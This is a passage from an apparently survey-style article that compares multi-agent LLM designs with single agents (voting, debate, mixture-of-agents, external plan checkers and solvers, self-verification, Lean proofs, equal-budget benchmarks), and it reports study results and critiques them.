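Anchan and Sen note that debate can change the majority vote even when it leaves the agents' average belief unchanged. In the example, five independent agents reach the right majority 68.3 per cent of the time. After one round of debate, this falls to 67.5 per cent because the agents have seen the same answers, which makes their errors correlated.

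The experiments used five agents on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgements about helpful replies. The table shows average accuracy, and its debate figures are for the best of nine debate designs for each model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (per cent) | Llama 3.1 8B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
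| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting outperformed debate with a third of the calls that even a two-round debate makes. For Qwen, however, voting's lead came entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which it scored 99 per cent and the debate with the best overall score got 76. On the other six sets, that debate averaged 73.4 per cent and voting 73.2. For Llama, voting led with or without the arithmetic questions. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates scored almost the same on the two sets tested. For these models, the evidence that debate adds little to voting is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

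Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate more useful by changing how agents update their answers. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, an agent adopts the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. In five-round debates with Qwen2.5-7B, the first rule raised average accuracy from 70.8 to 75.2 per cent and the second raised it to 75.8 per cent, mostly by preventing agents from abandoning correct answers. Neither rule beat plain voting on average.

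A third version raised accuracy to 82.9 per cent by locking in an agent's answer as soon as it was right. This requires an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. But it shows how much a debate could gain from a reliable way to recognise correct answers, since agents often found one that the group later abandoned.

### Voting, debate and layers at equal compute

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for teams. They tested 34 configurations of self-consistency, debate, mixture-of-agents and self-refinement (where a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer). They estimated running time from the amount of arithmetic and the time a chip needs to load the model's weights, and allowed up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought.

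In the main test, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives the best result for three of the methods.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | One answer | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4 |

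At comparable compute, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 2.7. Self-refinement did worse than a single chain of thought. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten answers, as one would expect if the copies make the same errors. Mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested.

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so neither lead is reliable on its own. The comparison also uses the best of many configurations, which favours methods with more settings to try. Wunderlich and colleagues point instead to the pattern across settings. They repeated selected tests with an 8-billion-parameter model and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Mixture-of-agents tended to be most efficient with one more proposer than layers, and debate always scored highest with two rounds. They recommend self-consistency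 when the compute budget is below about three times that of one chain.

Extra compute helped most on hard questions. On questions that a single chain got right less than a quarter of the time, average accuracy across the configurations that used the most compute rose from 8.4 to 17.4 per cent. On easy questions, it rose only from 94.4 to 96.6 per cent. If most copies make the same mistake, a vote will pick the wrong answer, but an aggregator that reads the reasoning may pick out a correct minority answer. That could explain why mixture-of-agents had a small lead.

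Both this study and Choi and colleagues' used models that are now old and don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning models already check and revise their own work in one chain, so a second copy that reads the work may have less to add.

### Different models in one team

If copies fail together because they are the same, a team of different models should have a lower error floor. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports that adding identical agents soon helps very little, while adding agents with different models, prompts or tools continues to help substantially. In the common-shock example, lowering the correlation from 0.12 to 0.03 would cut the floor from 0.66 per cent to about 0.17 per cent.

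Different instructions alone add little diversity among copies of a model. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer. A vote among these copies got one fewer of 300 school mathematics questions right than a vote among identical copies, and eight more of 272 medical questions. On the medical questions, debate among the copies with roles did slightly better than voting, but it did worse on the mathematics.

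Another problem with using different models is that some are weaker. Suppose one model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and two others are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote among the three is wrong 11 per cent of the time, so the strong model does better alone.

Wunderlich and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced some of the five 70-billion-parameter proposers with 8-billion-parameter ones. Accuracy fell from 71.4 per cent with no small proposers to 67.5 with two and 52.9 with five. A team of only three large proposers, with fewer layers, scored 70.1 per cent, so adding two small proposers to three large ones was worse than leaving them out. But the small model is much weaker than the large one, and because they come from the same family, there is little reason to expect them to make different mistakes. The test doesn't show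 what would happen with equally strong models from different companies.

Anchan and Sen cite a result by Artem Maryanskyy and colleagues that diversity in a team helps only if the selector, which chooses the team's final answer, is good enough, and hurts below that threshold. More varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right, but they also give a poor selector more ways to choose wrongly.

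## Checkers, solvers and code as modules

When several attempts at a problem give different answers, a system needs a reliable way to recognise a correct one. For some tasks, an ordinary program can do this. For example, it can simulate a delivery plan action by action and check whether every parcel arrives. A language model paired with such a program is a modular system, even though the added module isn't a language model.

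Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues make the best-known case for this design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argue that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but can propose plans for other programs to test.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which change the state. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

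On average, about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans worked in the tests that Kambhampati and colleagues cite. Its score fell from 34 per cent on Blocksworld to 4 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the same actions and objects misleading names. Renaming doesn't affect planning programs, so the researchers concluded that the model was recalling similar plans instead of working out new ones. They also argued that a system that takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way. That argument holds for a single forward pass, but a model can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens. They object that asking for written steps changes the original prompt, but the model still has to produce those steps itself.

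Their LLM-Modulo framework works as a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. Translators, which can be language models, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test strict requirements, such as preconditions, deadlines and budgets. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these can be language models too.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
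5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. A criticism may be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair.

If the hard critics are sound, they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they were given, so the system never returns one. But it may return nothing, because the model may never propose a plan that works. Somebody also has to supply the right rules, usually once for each kind of problem.

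With a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic, the loop raised accuracy to 82 per cent on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70 per cent on Logistics, a test about moving parcels by truck and plane. It reached only about 10 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed anything plausible. On a travel-planning test, the loop raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to about six times the 0.7 per cent achieved with the best earlier prompts, which was still below 5 per cent.

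### A faulty plan and its repair

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The accompanying table shows how a model might build it with a checker's help.

| Attempt | Proposed plan | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put B on C; put A on B | Action 2 fails: A is not clear, because C is on it |
| 2 | Put B on C; put C on the table; put A on B | Action 2 fails: C is not clear, because B is on it |
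| 3 | Put C on the table; put B on C; put A on B | Goal reached |

The first plan takes the two parts of the goal in a sensible order but doesn't account for how they interact. The second makes the most obvious change in response to the error message but runs into another obstacle. Only the third clears A before building anything. The checker tracks where each block is and compares every action with the rules, so it never has to search for a plan.

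Everything in those error messages follows from the plan and the rules, which the model already had. In information-theoretic terms, the checker therefore adds no new information, unlike the full records that helped a reviewer correct the appointments in Ao and colleagues' experiment. It adds a result that the model could have worked out but didn't. The factors of a large number are useful in the same way to someone who has only the number. Another copy of the model could also work out the result, but if it misjudges the same precondition, it will approve the same faulty plan.

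A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each proposed plan is right with probability p, and a critic accepts every right plan but also a fraction f of wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until the critic accepts, the plan it returns is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the critic accepts 20 per cent of wrong plans (f), 83 per cent of the plans it accepts are right when half the proposals are right, but only 21 per cent are when one proposal in twenty is right. More attempts don't help, because they also give the critic more wrong plans to accept. With a sound checker, f is zero and every returned plan is right. Outside checkers should therefore help most on problems that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

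### When models check themselves

In early experiments, self-checking made models less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on school mathematics had fallen from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent, and Llama 2's from 62.0 to 36.5. The models judged their own reasoning poorly, and GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

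Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revision as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on common-sense questions. But those questions have five options, so a model that followed each wrong answer with up to two guesses among the remaining options would have reached about 88 per cent.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by telling the model how to check a plan. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, test them against the current state and write out the resulting state. It followed the procedure of a checking program such as VAL, but in a chain of thought. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent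 when five critiques of each plan were put to a vote. Feedback from VAL gave 91.5 per cent.

On problems with three to seven blocks, detailed checking instructions raised accuracy from about 56 to 79.5 per cent, while a general request to verify the plan raised it only to 57.5. Bohnet and colleagues therefore refute the claim that language models can't check plans, and show why many earlier attempts failed. On a separate test set with three to seven blocks, accuracy was 92.7 per cent with an outside checker and 79.5 per cent with self-checking, mainly because the model approved faulty plans. Self-checking also used about six model calls per problem, compared with one for the baseline, so part of its gain may come from extra attempts.

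Reasoning models check their work without being asked, but most of this checking changes nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85 to 95 per cent of rechecks confirm an earlier step, and treats them as largely wasted. That may be too harsh, since a check that finds an error one time in ten could be worth the extra computation in a long chain. The errors that go unnoticed are a bigger problem. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning 17.3 per cent of the time and in another model's 44.1 per cent. Even with the other model's reasoning, it missed the flaw or ran out of space for its response more than half the time.

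*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to verify them, and that the improvement carried over to other models' solutions.

### Planning tests up to 2026

With PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes Blocksworld and Logistics, researchers can check whether the claim that models can't plan holds for each new generation. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model solved 97.8 per cent of the standard Blocksworld problems, but only 23.6 per cent of harder ones that needed at least 20 actions. It also gave a full plan for 54 per cent of the unsolvable problems. When the researchers put it in a loop with a sound checker, it solved 98.2 per cent of the harder problems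 within seven rounds, at 2.7 times the cost.

Some of that gain comes from retrying alone. If seven attempts were independent and each had the same 23.6 per cent chance of being right, at least one would be right 85 per cent of the time, and a checker that returned only pass or fail could identify it. Blind retries would probably succeed less often than that, because o1-preview solved mostly the shorter problems, so the error messages probably helped too.

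A solver does more than a checker because it finds the plan itself. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models translate a written problem into PDDL, a formal planning language, and repair the translation. An ordinary planning program then looks for a solution. The table gives results from both studies.

| Model and task | Added program | Alone (per cent) | With program (per cent) |
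|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, hard Blocksworld | Checker | 23.6 | 98.2 |
| o1-preview, travel planning | Checker | 10 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4, four PlanBench sets | Solver | 27.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four PlanBench sets | Solver | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, hard Sokoban | Solver | 76 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard Sokoban | Solver | 78 | 20 |

The solver helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench, and hurt both Gemini models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A solver works only on the problem it receives, so a translation error can ruin an answer that the model would have got right alone. GPT-5.4's unaided score is suspiciously low, since the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6 per cent on the same sets. The way GPT-5.4 was run may therefore explain much of its gain. A language model graded the answers, and its scores for the same set of answers varied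 by up to 12 points.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides stronger evidence about models working alone. The researchers created 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and used VAL only to grade the answers. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

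This overturns the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. Planning programs are still useful, because they often solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, whereas the models need large clusters of chips. The two also have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 44 to 23 on a task about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and the program led by 31 to 16 on a task about planetary rovers. Using the better one in each domain would have solved 279 problems, but choosing it would have required hindsight.

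Less familiar tasks remain hard. On *MindTopo* (2026), a test of topological puzzles about properties such as enclosure and knots, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average planning score of the models tested, at 49.8 per cent. On a subset where people scored 99.9 per cent, the best of 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.8 per cent. A checker may not close gaps like this by itself. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) found that precise external feedback sometimes fixed a plan that was nearly right, but not reliably. That work also trained a model on plans that the checker VAL had accepted.

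### Writing a program instead of the moves

A model that writes code has far fewer steps to get right. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines: it moves all the disks but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. The program doesn't get longer as disks are added, so the model's chance of a mistake doesn't grow either. This avoids the failures that Shojaee and colleagues found when models carried out a known method step by step in the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle.

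Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested models on the river-crossing puzzle with and without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs of people and a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible". With Python, it wrote a breadth-first search, which tries every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved the same cases with the same tool.

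With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are about two trillion ways to arrange the people and the boat before the rules exclude any, so neither model could try them all. GPT-4o guessed a pattern, used Python to write out the moves and returned an invalid answer. O4-mini's first idea was also wrong, but it ran a simulation, saw the plan fail and switched to a method that worked. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a tool for carrying out a plan is much more useful when the model also tests the plan with it. A simulator would also have stopped the small model in *BeyondBench* at its first illegal move.

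In a wider test, Song, Yue and Zhang (*Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, 2025) gave models a Python interpreter or a scratchpad that let them save the state of a puzzle and continue in a new prompt. Reasoning models then solved river and block puzzles they had previously failed, and they consistently outperformed models that don't reason at length. Both kinds of model still failed to solve some puzzles.

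Running code can also hide weak reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the written reasoning shallower. It also found that the reasoning became less coherent as models called tools more often. For example, a program that tests a formula on a million numbers may lead a model to the right answer without showing why the formula always holds.

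### What a proof checker adds

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small core program checks every inference. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model can write the numbers as r + r and s + s. It must then name a number that gives their sum when added to itself. Lean accepts the proof if the model names r + s, because the equation then follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the model names r × s instead, Lean rejects the proof and displays the equation that remains unproved.

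The model chooses which intermediate results to prove, finds the ideas and writes the steps. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, which largely stops errors from accumulating. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Without a checker, only about one attempt in 23,000 would get every step right. If a checker rejects the wrong steps as they occur, the model can redo them, and it needs to write about 1,010 steps in total if its errors are independent. Later steps can also use an accepted result without anyone rereading its proof. But Lean doesn't check whether a valid step helps to complete the proof.

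Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If the assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them and Lean will accept the proof. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Anthropic's computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that a language model with a checker can solve a problem that had been open since Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979. The model could not have recalled a known solution, as it could for the Tower of Hanoi, and nobody has to trust its account of its own reasoning. This makes machine-checked mathematics the strongest case for adding a checker to a language model. However, the proof isn't a controlled comparison. The same model might have found a correct proof without a checker, though mathematicians would then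 have had to verify it by hand.

### The same tools for one agent

A single agent can use all of these programs. O4-mini wrote its search, ran it and corrected itself in one context, and an agent can send a proof to Lean and read the errors in the same way. Brooker (2025), an engineer, argues that the important question is what models can do with tools such as code interpreters, databases and logic solvers. The success of such combinations is evidence that tools help, but it doesn't show that adding more agents does.

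La Malfa and colleagues' system uses several language-model agents. When the researchers removed the one that writes its own instructions for each problem, success rates hardly changed, although the remaining agents needed more calls. This suggests that the exact choice of agents mattered little. But the study didn't test a single agent with the same planning program, so the system's gains aren't evidence that several agents work better than one.

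A checker makes it easier for a team of agents to save time. If each attempt at a proof has a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one success, and the checker will identify it without a vote or a debate. Twenty agents can make those attempts at once. One agent that makes them in turn, starting afresh each time, has the same chance of success but may take 20 times as long.

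## Comparisons on reasoning questions at equal budgets

A system with a proof checker or a simulator can keep trying until it succeeds. Most questions come with no such program, so the system has to commit to an answer. Researchers then compare designs by how often they answer correctly with a given amount of computation. A single agent usually matches or beats a team by this measure, but there are exceptions, some of which depend on what the researchers counted as computation.

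### The first matched budgets

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, were among the first to compare reasoning methods at equal budgets. They allowed each method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five sets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-hop questions. Self-consistency beat multi-agent debate on four sets and matched it on the fifth, the multi-hop set HotpotQA. Much of the improvement that earlier papers had credited to their methods came from using more tokens.

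They found one clear exception in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. A method called Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps, judge them and continue from the most promising. With GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts beat self-consistency by a wide margin even at equal budgets, because the other methods soon stopped improving. With GPT-3.5, it did much worse than self-consistency.

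Wang and colleagues measured budgets in money, tokens and queries, and two methods can be equal on one measure but differ greatly on another. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and each answer 300. Eighteen separate answers use 9,000 tokens in total, including the question each time. A debate among six agents over three rounds also takes 18 queries and generates the same number of tokens, but if each agent rereads all the earlier answers, the total is 41,400 tokens, more than four times as many.

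### One agent against five teams

Tran and Kiela matched only thinking tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue. Their prompts contained the question but no documents, so the models had to answer from memory.

The single agent received the whole budget for one chain of thought. A second version of it also had to list ambiguities and possible readings of the question before answering, because the Gemini models tended to stop thinking early. The five teams divided the same budget among their members:

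- In the sequential team, workers carry out a planner's steps in order.
- In the subtask team, workers solve independent parts of the question at the same time.
- In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each read the whole question.
- In the debate team, two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and leave the choice to a judge.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

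The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Single agent, longer thinking | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
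| Roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads the best team by three points. At 10,000 tokens, it leads three of the teams by less than one point, which is too little to matter, and only the two teams that split the question into parts remain clearly behind. These results better support the claim that splitting a short question hurts than the claim that extra agents always hurt.

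The sequential team did badly even though every worker saw the original question, the plan and the earlier workers' outputs. Workers didn't see the reasoning behind those outputs. The prompts may also have hurt performance, because they limited each worker to thinking about its own step and barred the final agent from solving the question itself. An agent that noticed an early mistake therefore had little scope to correct it.

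Results differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. At 10,000 tokens, the single DeepSeek agent beat the sequential team by 41.7 to 32.7 per cent on MuSiQue, while the two designs tied at 69 per cent on FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget, for example by 47.0 to 41.9 per cent at 5,000 tokens. The longer-thinking single agent scored 45.5 per cent, closing most of that gap.

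Small gaps in these results deserve little weight. Some of the published confidence intervals are too narrow for the number of questions, and one score of 45.8 per cent lies outside its interval of 44.2 to 45.5.

### What the budgets measured

Teams lead by up to eight points at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela note that neither design produces useful reasoning at that budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did not keep strictly to the budget. At a nominal 100 tokens, its teams used roughly 220 to 400, while the single agent used 84. Without Gemini, debate's lead falls from 8.0 to 4.2 points, and it is only 2.2 points with the two open models, where Tran and Kiela could enforce the limit. Messages between agents also appear not to count as thinking tokens, which matters most when the budget is tiny.

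At high budgets the problem is reversed, because a model can use less than its budget. The table shows how many thinking tokens Qwen3 used on MuSiQue when it was allowed 10,000.

| System | Tokens used | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1,462 | 27.1 |
| Sequential | 1,811 | 23.1 |
| Debate | 4,465 | 24.4 |
| Ensemble | 6,230 | 24.5 |

The single agent was the most accurate and used less than a third as many tokens as debate. For this model, comparing actual token use rather than token budgets would strengthen the case for a single agent. The agent had enough budget left to answer the question several more times, but Tran and Kiela didn't test a majority vote over such answers. Their ensemble relies on a judge, so its low score may reflect poor choices by the judge.

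With Gemini, even the number of thinking tokens actually used is uncertain. At a budget of 10,000 tokens, Google's interface reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a single agent, used an average of 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, but the reasoning it displayed came to only about 359. If the displayed text is a summary, the reported figure is the better measure. Tran and Kiela could not determine how Google calculates that figure, so they compared the systems at equal requested budgets.

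The way tokens are counted can change the conclusion. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at a budget of 500 tokens, debate beat the single agent on MuSiQue by 43.5 to 39.1 per cent. The reported count is 310 tokens for debate and 442 for the single agent, which would mean that debate did better with fewer tokens. But counting the displayed text gives about 549 for debate and 323 for the single agent. Neither count includes the prompts that the debaters and the judge had to read.

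### Where each design went wrong

Tran and Kiela compared the answers of the single agent and the sequential team on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens.

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the single agent right | 124 | 96 |
| Only the team right | 72 | 60 |
| Both right | 265 | 209 |
| Neither right | 714 | 810 |

With both models, the single agent's lead is too large to be explained by chance. But the team also correctly answered many questions that the single agent missed. With Gemini, choosing the better of the two answers to every question would have scored 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the single agent alone.

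The Gemini team wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single agent and considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This breadth helped when the single agent had settled too early on a wrong candidate, but hurt when the team drifted away from the conditions in the question. Both systems also sometimes had the correct answer in their reasoning but not in their final answer. This happened to the team in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, and to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

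When both systems failed, the right answer appeared in their reasoning only about 3 per cent of the time. Tran and Kiela attribute this to drifting chains of thought. A simpler explanation is that the models often didn't know the facts, since they had no documents to consult. Neither design can supply missing facts, so well over half of the questions are of little use for comparing how well the two systems reason.

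Neither rewording the questions nor using newer versions of Gemini with unlimited thinking changed the ranking. Gemini 2 Flash scored 34.7 per cent alone and 30.8 as a sequential team, but the gap almost disappeared with the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 49.1 and 48.9.

### Reasoning from damaged notes

Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that a team can overtake a single agent that makes poor use of its context. To test this, they had Qwen3 write its reasoning, damaged that text, and then asked it for an answer. They damaged the text by deleting words, replacing words with a blank marker (masking), replacing tokens with random ones (substitution), or inserting irrelevant sentences.

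| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent (per cent) | Sequential team (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30 per cent masked | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 70 per cent masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 30 per cent substituted | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 70 per cent substituted | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70 per cent deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single agent under heavy masking and substitution, though only the lead under substitution is reasonably clear. With 70 per cent of its reasoning replaced, the single agent scored 20.0 per cent, the same as with only 100 thinking tokens, so it had in effect lost the benefit of thinking.

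The team's score barely moved, probably because the procedure damages an agent's private reasoning but not the output it writes afterwards. Each worker therefore passes a clean message to the next, while the single agent has only one damaged text to work from. This is good evidence that short written results protect against corrupted notes. It is weaker evidence about long contexts, because the reasoning was at most 1,000 tokens long, and random words are not much like the outdated plans and old tool results that fill a real agent's context. A single agent that wrote down its conclusions at intervals might have the same protection.

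### Automated teams and an expert's team

Tran and Kiela designed their teams by hand and used the same designs for every question. In other systems, a program or a model chooses the team. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these automated frameworks with self-consistency, which took a vote among five answers. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on science, mathematics, programming and research questions. They reported what each system cost, including the cost of searching for a team design, but did not hold tokens or spending equal across systems.

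With GPT-4o, self-consistency beat all six frameworks on all four sets. It also scored highest on the research questions with every model. On 166 graduate-level science questions with GPT-5, self-consistency scored 87.3 per cent and cost $46, while one framework, MAS-Zero, scored 86.7 per cent and cost $637.

Mathematics was the main exception. On 168 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, GPT-5 scored 33.9 per cent with self-consistency and 38.2 with MAS-Zero, at eleven times the cost. MAS-Orchestra, which uses a trained orchestrator, scored 37.6 and cost only about a quarter more than self-consistency. With Gemini, the MaAS framework scored 34.5 per cent and self-consistency scored 26.2, at almost the same cost.

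The apparent team advantage at equal cost in that last result amounts to 14 questions in a single run. On this test MaAS could also choose a "Programmer" module, which the vote lacked, so some of the gain may have come from code. Other wins at low cost were less consistent. On the science questions, the DyLAN framework beat self-consistency by four points with both Gemini and GPT-OSS while costing less, but it lost by five points with GPT-5.

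The comparison also favours self-consistency because Jwalapuram and colleagues measured it alongside several frameworks and reported its best score. This could explain a team's narrow loss, but not a tenfold difference in cost.

To explain the poor results, they examined what the automated teams did. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately in about 70 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90 per cent with GPT-5, so they usually had nothing to discuss. Making them all general assistants worked slightly better than giving them expert roles. In MAS-Zero, the component that picks the final answer strongly favoured the earliest candidates and chose one from the later, more elaborate rounds less than 15 per cent of the time. A third framework, AFlow, searches for a good workflow, but half of its 14 final designs asked the same question three times and combined the answers. These systems were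 mostly a more expensive form of self-consistency.

A team designed by someone who understands the task can do much better. Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 problems in which a model reads share prices and trading records for two to six investors. In one problem, three investors have sold Nvidia shares at $184.84 but not yet bought them. The model must find who could first buy them at a price that would give their whole portfolio a 1 per cent profit. The answer is George, whose earlier trades made money, so he could pay up to $189.67, and the price was low enough from the first day. Michael could pay up to $181.82 and had to wait until 20 January. Kevin had lost money and needed a price of $165.97, which the shares never reached.

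In the expert design, one agent extracts the names, the profit target and the rule for choosing a winner. A second group of agents finds each investor's trades and prices, and a third calculates the results from those extracts alone. An ordinary Python program assigns the work, runs the investors' chains in parallel and picks the winner.

| Model | Self-consistency (per cent) | Cost | Expert design (per cent) | Cost |
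|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | $170 | 22.6 | $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | $15 | 36.1 | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0 | $478 | 96.5 | $555 |

GPT-5 gained nearly 40 points from using a team and cost 16 per cent more, the largest team advantage in any of these comparisons. The best automated framework reached 63 per cent and cost nearly twice as much as self-consistency.

A rough calculation shows why GPT-4o gained so little. The problems have about four investors on average. If each investor requires three subtasks and one mistake spoils the answer, a system has to get 12 subtasks right. GPT-5's success rate of 96.5 per cent then implies that it gets each subtask right about 99.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o's 22.6 per cent implies about 88 per cent. Dividing the work can stop a capable model from losing its place, but it can't make a model reliable at retrieval and arithmetic if the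 model makes mistakes even on short subtasks. Jwalapuram and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's result to persistent retrieval and arithmetic errors.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using several agents. The expert supplied the right procedure, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the Tower of Hanoi, and a program made the final comparison. The self-consistency baseline had neither. A single GPT-5 agent with the same procedure in its prompt and a Python interpreter would be a much closer rival. Context length may not explain much either. The paper describes the price data as more than 50,000 tokens long in one place, but its own statistics give an average prompt of about 4,300. (They estimate this from word counts, which probably understates the length of tables of numbers.)

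### One agent in every role

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), Jiawei Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues tested whether a good procedure needs separate agents. They had one agent play every role in turn in workflows designed for several agents. When the workflow reaches the reviewer, for example, the program adds the reviewer's instructions to the end of the same conversation, so the agent still has everything it has read and written in its context.

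They prove that this produces the same distribution of results as separate agents if all the agents use the same model and see the same history, the tools behave predictably, and the choice of the next agent depends only on that history. At each step, both systems give the same text to the same model, so their outputs have the same distribution. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' theorem about replaying a team is more general, since it covers agents with separate contexts, but it needs a specially constructed network, while this method works with an existing model.

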